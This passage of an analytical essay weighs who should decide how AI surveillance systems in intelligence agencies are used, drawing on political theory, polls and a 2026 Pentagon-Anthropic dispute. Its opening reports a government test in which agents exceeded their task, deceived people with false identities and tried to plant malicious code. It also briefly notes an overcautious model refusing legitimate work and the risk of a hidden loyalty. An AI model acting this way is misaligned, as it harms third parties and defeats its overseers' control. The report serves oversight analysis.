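All of this assumes the agent does what its designers intended. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents went beyond the task it had given them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, staff ran a computer security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

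In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The figures don't show how often agents would misbehave in an intelligence agency. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they did not break out of their test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond its instructions. AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Nobody had trained these models to the standard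 that O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

Still, AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone. They did so to finish the task. An agent told to find out who is helping a charity might likewise search a database it has no permission to use, because the answer is there. If the same model does the search and decides whether the search is allowed, one fault can compromise both the search and the check on it. A model with a hidden loyalty would be worse, while an overcautious one might refuse legitimate work, as Claude did at an American health agency.

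AISI concluded that containment should not rely on a model to stay within its boundaries. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. An intelligence agency could similarly use separate software to decide which datasets an agent may open. An agent without access to the border files cannot search them, however it interprets the law. Training the agent to follow the law would then be a useful second safeguard, mainly against misuse of data it is allowed to open.

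### Running a second system

Each of these designs controls only the system it is built into. Whoever controls the hardware and the data feed can keep a readable copy of the data and run another system on it. That system would need no one else's key and would write nothing to the log or the public ledger. It could use a model that anyone can download, with its refusals trained away. Feigenbaum and Ford acknowledge that researchers can't stop agencies from building their own tools or hiring companies to build them.

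A legislature can make it harder for an agency to supply a second system with data by requiring phone companies to encrypt their records before handing them over, using keys that the agency doesn't hold alone. The agency would then need a company's help to get a readable copy, and more people would know about it. This wouldn't work for calls that the agency intercepts abroad with its own equipment. It also wouldn't work for purchased location data, because the agency could buy a second copy from the broker.

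Inspectors can also look for signs of a second system. They could compare the number of records that companies say they delivered with the number that entered the controlled system, and they could check an agency's spending on storage and computing against what that system needs. They need the right to enter the buildings, see the accounts and ask the engineers where each cable goes.

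## Who should decide how the system is used

Inspectors have these rights only if someone with authority grants them, and whoever grants them can usually take them away. Someone also has to decide on the search rules, split keys and purposes. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, officials, executives and campaigners argued in public about who should decide. They and earlier political theorists have proposed the elected executive, the legislature, judges or independent commissioners, the company that builds the model, and the public.

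### The elected executive

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, made the executive branch's case in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* (2026). Congress passes surveillance laws, the president signs them, and agencies write regulations under them. Michael said it was "not democratic" for one company to add policies beyond what Congress had passed. Voters can't remove the head of a software company the way they can remove a president.

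Michael also argued that the military needs to act quickly, since it might have 90 seconds to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile. That is a reason not to consult a supplier about missile defence, but it has little to do with searching stored records, where emergency procedures already cover urgent cases.

He added that the Pentagon had "always complied" with surveillance law. That is too strong, since courts ruled in 2011 and 2015 against programmes run by the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

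In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule offer a theory that supports the executive. They argue that in a modern state the president acts first, Congress passes broad laws and then mostly reacts, and judges defer to officials in emergencies because the officials know more. In their view, law therefore restrains a president less, and politics more, than many lawyers believe. A president needs public support to get things done, so one whom people distrust has a reason to constrain himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or publishing more than he has to.

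This mainly describes how presidents behave, so it doesn't show that a president ought to decide alone. It also applies better to wars than to databases, because voters notice a war but may never hear that an agency has added a union's phone records to its system. Public pressure did make OpenAI strengthen its surveillance clause, but only after OpenAI had published the first version.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only while the master allows it, so he has to keep the master happy. By this standard, an agency that can search everyone's records whenever it chooses dominates everyone, even if it never runs a search. The Pentagon's assurance that it had no interest in mass surveillance would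 therefore not have satisfied Pettit.

Pettit doesn't object to state power that people control. Elections give them part of that control, and they must also be able to contest particular decisions before an impartial body. Use "within the law" therefore satisfies him only if the law really limits what officials can do, and it barely limits what they can do with purchased location data.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If an agency would almost certainly never search a nurse's records, she has lost very little freedom. But she can't estimate that likelihood without knowing how the agency behaves, and the agency keeps its behavior secret. So even on Carter and Kramer's view, she has a good reason to want someone else to check what the agency does.

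### The legislature

Daniel Castro, vice president of the technology think tank ITIF, said that the government shouldn't settle military uses of AI through "ad hoc standoffs" with individual companies (ITIF, 2026). He argued that if the military considers a capability essential, Congress should debate it openly and write the answer into law. The military would then know what it could buy, and companies would know what they had to supply.

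*American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, a Bulwark essay by someone who helped write the 2004 law reorganising the intelligence agencies, argues from the constitution that Congress should decide. Congress has the power to fund the agencies, confirm their leaders and authorise their surveillance, and these powers don't pass to the president when Congress fails to use them. The essay also urges Congress to renew Section 702 without changes, so wanting Congress to decide doesn't always mean wanting stricter limits.

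A legislature includes the opposition, which gives it an advantage over a president with an equally good electoral mandate. Members who lose a vote can still explain in public what they think is wrong with the law. This works much better for a general rule than for a secret programme. Senator Wyden, for example, could not publicly correct a false answer about NSA collection because the programme was secret.

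### Judges and independent commissioners

In 1972 the Nixon administration told the Supreme Court that it could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant, partly because security matters were too subtle and complex for judges. The court unanimously rejected this position in *United States v. United States District Court*. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the officials who investigate should not be the only ones who decide when to use such methods. He added that if a threat is too subtle to explain to a court, there may not be a good enough reason for the surveillance.

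Powell's reply works well for a search aimed at one person. A judge can read the facts about the nurse's eleven calls and decide whether they justify opening her emails. Whether an agency should use the same system to look for people who have overstayed their visas is largely a policy question, and evidence about one person cannot settle it. A judge can rule that the constitution forbids this use, as Germany's court did with some kinds of analysis. But if the constitution allows it, an unelected judge has no special claim to decide whether the agency should do it.

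Commissioners could bring technical knowledge that most judges lack. In the United States, though, a president can probably dismiss any commissioner whose decisions bind an agency, so a court would be a better choice there for an independent decision-maker.

Rahul Sagar had earlier doubted that any test could force an unwilling government to justify its secrets. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he considers who else might judge them. Judges rarely know enough to contradict an official who says that disclosure would cause harm. Legislators can obtain more information, but if they review it in secret, citizens have to trust them as well. The remaining option is leaks, but an official who leaks has appointed himself the judge of what the public should know. Sagar would accept a leak only if it reveals serious wrongdoing, rests on strong evidence, and discloses no more than it needs to. The leaker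 should normally also give a name.

He shows that none of these people is fully trustworthy. But a second person's opinion can still help, even if citizens can't verify either opinion, as long as the two people have different reasons to hide things. A judge with life tenure, for example, doesn't have to protect a budget or please a minister.

### The developer

The case for the company comes mostly from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who claimed less authority for it than his critics suggested. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) distinguished "high-level usage areas" from "operational decision-making". He said that operational decision-making belonged to the military, that no private company should be involved in it, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned only high-level usage areas.

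For the agency that flagged the nurse, this would give the supplier some say over the system's purposes but none over whether an analyst may look her up. This distinction is harder to make with AI than with older software, because an analyst can now rank everyone in a city with a single question. The analyst would consider that search an operation, but Anthropic would probably consider it mass surveillance.

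It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a supplier is trying to interfere with how its system is used or only asking about safety. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in the Venezuela raid, Pentagon officials took it as interference. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that a supplier might simply want to discuss how to use an unpredictable new technology safely.

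In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he excluded domestic surveillance because AI can turn the scattered records that agencies already buy into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

An interviewer then asked Amodei why Americans should trust a private chief executive with such decisions (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He replied that a company can choose what to sell, and a government that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. He also said Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could do reliably. He agreed that Congress should settle the matter in the long run, but said it was slow and the company had to "draw a line in the sand" in the meantime.

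The interviewer pointed out that Boeing doesn't tell the air force how to use its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, but AI changes too fast for them to know it as well. The interviewer then asked how Congress would ever catch up. Amodei said there was "only catching up once", because the issues were few. This is his weakest answer, because if models change as quickly as he says, they will raise new issues after Congress has dealt with the first two.

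Amodei's point about choosing what to sell is stronger. It partly answers the objection that nobody elected him, because a company can decline a contract without the mandate it would need to govern. But when there is no alternative supplier, a refusal can have much the same effect as a veto. DefenseScoop reported that Claude was the only advanced language model cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. Officers had told Amodei that losing it would set them back by six months or more. As other suppliers enter those networks, Anthropic's lack of a mandate matters less, but its refusal also has less effect.

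The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Department of Defense’s Power Grab* (2026) defended companies' right to keep such limits and said no administration should "strong-arm" them into supplying surveillance technology. On Pettit's theory, this protection is still insecure because the company can withdraw it at will. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the negotiations.

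### The public directly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that large assemblies of randomly chosen citizens should do much of the lawmaking. Members would hear experts, debate and decide, and would not need money or a party to take part. Such an assembly could decide whether an agency may analyse purchased location data at all. But it could not examine the agency's results without becoming another committee sworn to secrecy, which would raise Thompson's problem again.

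Two countries have put intelligence laws to a popular vote. In September 2016, 65.5% of Swiss voters approved a law that let their intelligence service tap phones and break into computers. In March 2018, Dutch voters narrowly rejected a new intelligence law in an advisory referendum, by 49.4% to 46.5%. The Dutch government made some concessions and brought the law into force that May. Parliament abolished advisory referendums soon afterwards.

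These votes suggest that the public can judge the broad terms of an intelligence law, and that the result isn't predictable. But each voter could only accept or reject a long statute as a whole, so someone who liked the Dutch review board but disliked bulk interception couldn't express both views in their vote.

### What pollsters asked

Polls are the other way to ask the public. Those on the Anthropic dispute include Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), which ITIF commissioned; a YouGov poll for *The Economist* (2026); and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The table paraphrases the choices they offered.

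| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% to 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | Companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their AI, or the military should be able to use it any way it wants | 44% to 25% |
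| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | If a company objects to some uses, the company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military may use any important US technology | 42%, 23% and 17% |

The company did best in all three, but the questions mostly offered people a choice between a company and the military. Many of the people who told Change Research they wanted "something else" called for Congress to set rules. Morning Consult also found that 46% wanted the government to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant.

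The survey question closest to intelligence work comes from Demand Progress, a campaign group. In its *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 66% of 1,251 likely voters said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. The words "force" and "unrestricted" probably raised that figure.

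One survey points partly the other way. Robbins (2026), who works at a marketing agency, reports that 48% of 1,000 Americans approved of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and 24% disapproved. But only 24% thought the government alone should decide how the military uses AI. He doesn't give the wording of the questions, so the first result is hard to interpret.

Support for limits set by companies doesn't seem to come from trust in those companies. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a CBS News (2026) poll doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%. The military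 and AI companies each got 14%.

Opinion may also depend on who is in office. In Change Research's poll, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic, while 62% of Republicans sided with Defense Secretary Hegseth. In Morning Consult's sample, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The polls are decent evidence that Americans want some limit on the government, but they don't reliably show who Americans think should set it.

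### Comparing the five answers

The table compares the possible decision-makers on their electoral mandate, knowledge of what the system does, independence from the agency, speed, and power to stop a particular use of the system.

| | Mandate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Strong, but voters can't judge what they never hear about | Best access, though senior officials may not know what each agency does | None, because it runs the agency | Minutes to days | Complete, if it wants to stop |
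| Legislature | Strong, and includes the opposition | Depends on what agencies disclose | Weaker when the president's party is in control | Months to years | Through laws and money, but the president can veto a bill |
| Judges or commissioners | Indirect | Good on one case, but often from one side only | Strong for judges, weak for American commissioners | Hours to months | Limited to what comes before them |
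| Developer | None | Knows the model but often can't see its use | Depends on how much it needs government contracts | Immediate if it hosts the model | Small on a classified network |
| Public | Direct | Lowest | Complete | Years | At elections, or in a binding referendum |

The executive has the best access to the facts but no independence, while the public is independent but has the least access to the facts. Each weakness matters more for some decisions than for others. Speed matters when an analyst runs an urgent search but hardly matters when a government widens the system's purposes. A democratic mandate matters most for deciding those purposes and least for checking whether an analyst had facts about a particular person.

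### Who makes each decision

The next table therefore separates the six decisions behind the nurse's airport stops. For each decision, it shows the current American arrangement and what each answer would change. The advocates didn't discuss every decision, so some entries extend their arguments.

| Decision | Now | Executive | Legislature | Judges or commissioners | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
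| Acquire the system | Agency, with money from Congress | Agency | Committees approve major systems | Commissioner checks legality | Company chooses whether to sell | Assembly approves the type of system |
| Add data | Agency; FISC approves procedures for Section 702 data | President sets the rules | Statute lists permitted sources | Judge approves each new source | Contract excludes some data | Voters approve the sources |
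| Set purposes | President and agency heads, within statutes | The same | Statute lists purposes | Judge approves each change | Contract bars some purposes | Voters approve the list |
| Run a search | Analyst; also a lawyer if the FBI searches Section 702 data for an American | Analyst | Analyst, within the statute | Judge approves searches for residents | Model refuses some requests | Analyst |
| Act against a person | Usually an official | Official | Official, using criteria in a statute | Judge or tribunal can overrule | Official | Official |
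| Switch it off | President or agency head; Congress by law or funding; FISC for Section 702 procedures | President | Congress, or an expiry date | Judge who finds a breach | Company, if it hosts the model | Voters |

The "Executive" column is close to the "Now" column, so Michael was largely defending the existing arrangement. Outsiders have most of their influence over Section 702 data. For commercial data, the executive makes nearly every decision unless Congress withholds funding. Amodei objected specifically to using AI on commercial data.

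### The Director's two jobs

The executive also changed who advises it on AI. On 4 October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Clayton already oversees the national intelligence budget and coordinates the intelligence agencies, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) explains. He and the attorney general submit the yearly Section 702 certifications to the FISC, and by law his office leads the review that determines how much of the court's major opinions the public can read.

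The new job seems less powerful than it sounds. International Business Times UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) described the group's powers as unclear at its launch. The group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, and Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The charter gives the group 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff. The report must cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

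No reported provision of the charter lets Clayton approve an agency's AI system, change its purposes or switch it off. Any power he has over those decisions comes from his first job. His new role gives him influence over advice that may shape later rules. He speaks for the agencies that search the data, and he now also leads the group that will advise the president on protecting people from such searches. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the agencies had wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models.

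There are sensible reasons for the choice. Hackers and foreign governments may misuse advanced models, and the intelligence agencies know more about both than most departments do. The Senate also confirmed Clayton as Director, so its committees can call him to testify. But in its first public warning, the Force told AI companies to report their incidents promptly, and Michael, one of its vice chairs, will build the reporting system. The companies will answer to the official who negotiated against Anthropic. The Force has so far announced nothing comparable for agencies that misuse a model.

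The Justice Department's own task force has a similar gap. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's memorandum covers misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. The memorandum doesn't list misuse by American agencies. Trump created Clayton's group, and a president could dissolve it just as easily. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times reports.

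### Divided authority and its costs

Dividing the decisions among all five is one way to use their strengths. Congress could list the permitted purposes and data sources in a public statute. A judge could approve each new use within that list, and any search of a whole population. The agency could run ordinary searches without outside approval. The supplier could refuse uses for which its model was unreliable. The public would know the permitted purposes and could vote against the members of Congress who chose them.

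James Madison's classic argument for dividing power, in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), is that people in each branch will want to protect their own authority and so have a reason to resist the others. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes replied in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American legislators are often more loyal to their party than to Congress. So congressional committees check a president mainly when his opponents control them, as Democrats will from January 2027. This is a good reason to include judges and to give the minority party its own right to demand information.

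Dividing oversight among several bodies also protects people if one of them fails. The civil liberties board lost its quorum in 2025, but Justice Department lawyers and the FISC kept reviewing the FBI's searches. If the board had been the only check, outside review would have ended.

The obvious cost is delay, and some proper work will never happen. Three independent reviewers, like the three officials in the earlier example, may let through only one improper request in eight. But if each of them also wrongly refuses one proper request in ten, together they block

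1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of the proper ones. For a permanent change of purpose, that may be acceptable, because the agency can improve its case and apply again. For a search after a bomb threat it would be intolerable, so urgent searches would still need an emergency procedure.

If every body involved must agree before a system is stopped, an agency can keep using it until the last one is convinced. But if any one body can stop it permanently, a single mistaken judge can shut down work that a legislature approved. A reasonable compromise is a temporary stop. One body could suspend a use for, say, two weeks, after which it would resume unless another body agreed to extend the suspension.

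Dividing authority can also let everyone escape blame, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. For example, the FBI, the Justice Department, the court and Congress each helped run or check the searches made with the FBI's filter tools, so any of them could blame another.

To address this, the statute could make one named official answerable for each decision, since a signature from each body would not fix the problem. It could also say that approval by a judge or committee doesn't excuse an official who gave them false or incomplete facts. In the nurse's case, one official would answer for joining the border files to the call records and another for the watchlisting, and neither could avoid responsibility by saying that a court had signed the annual certification.
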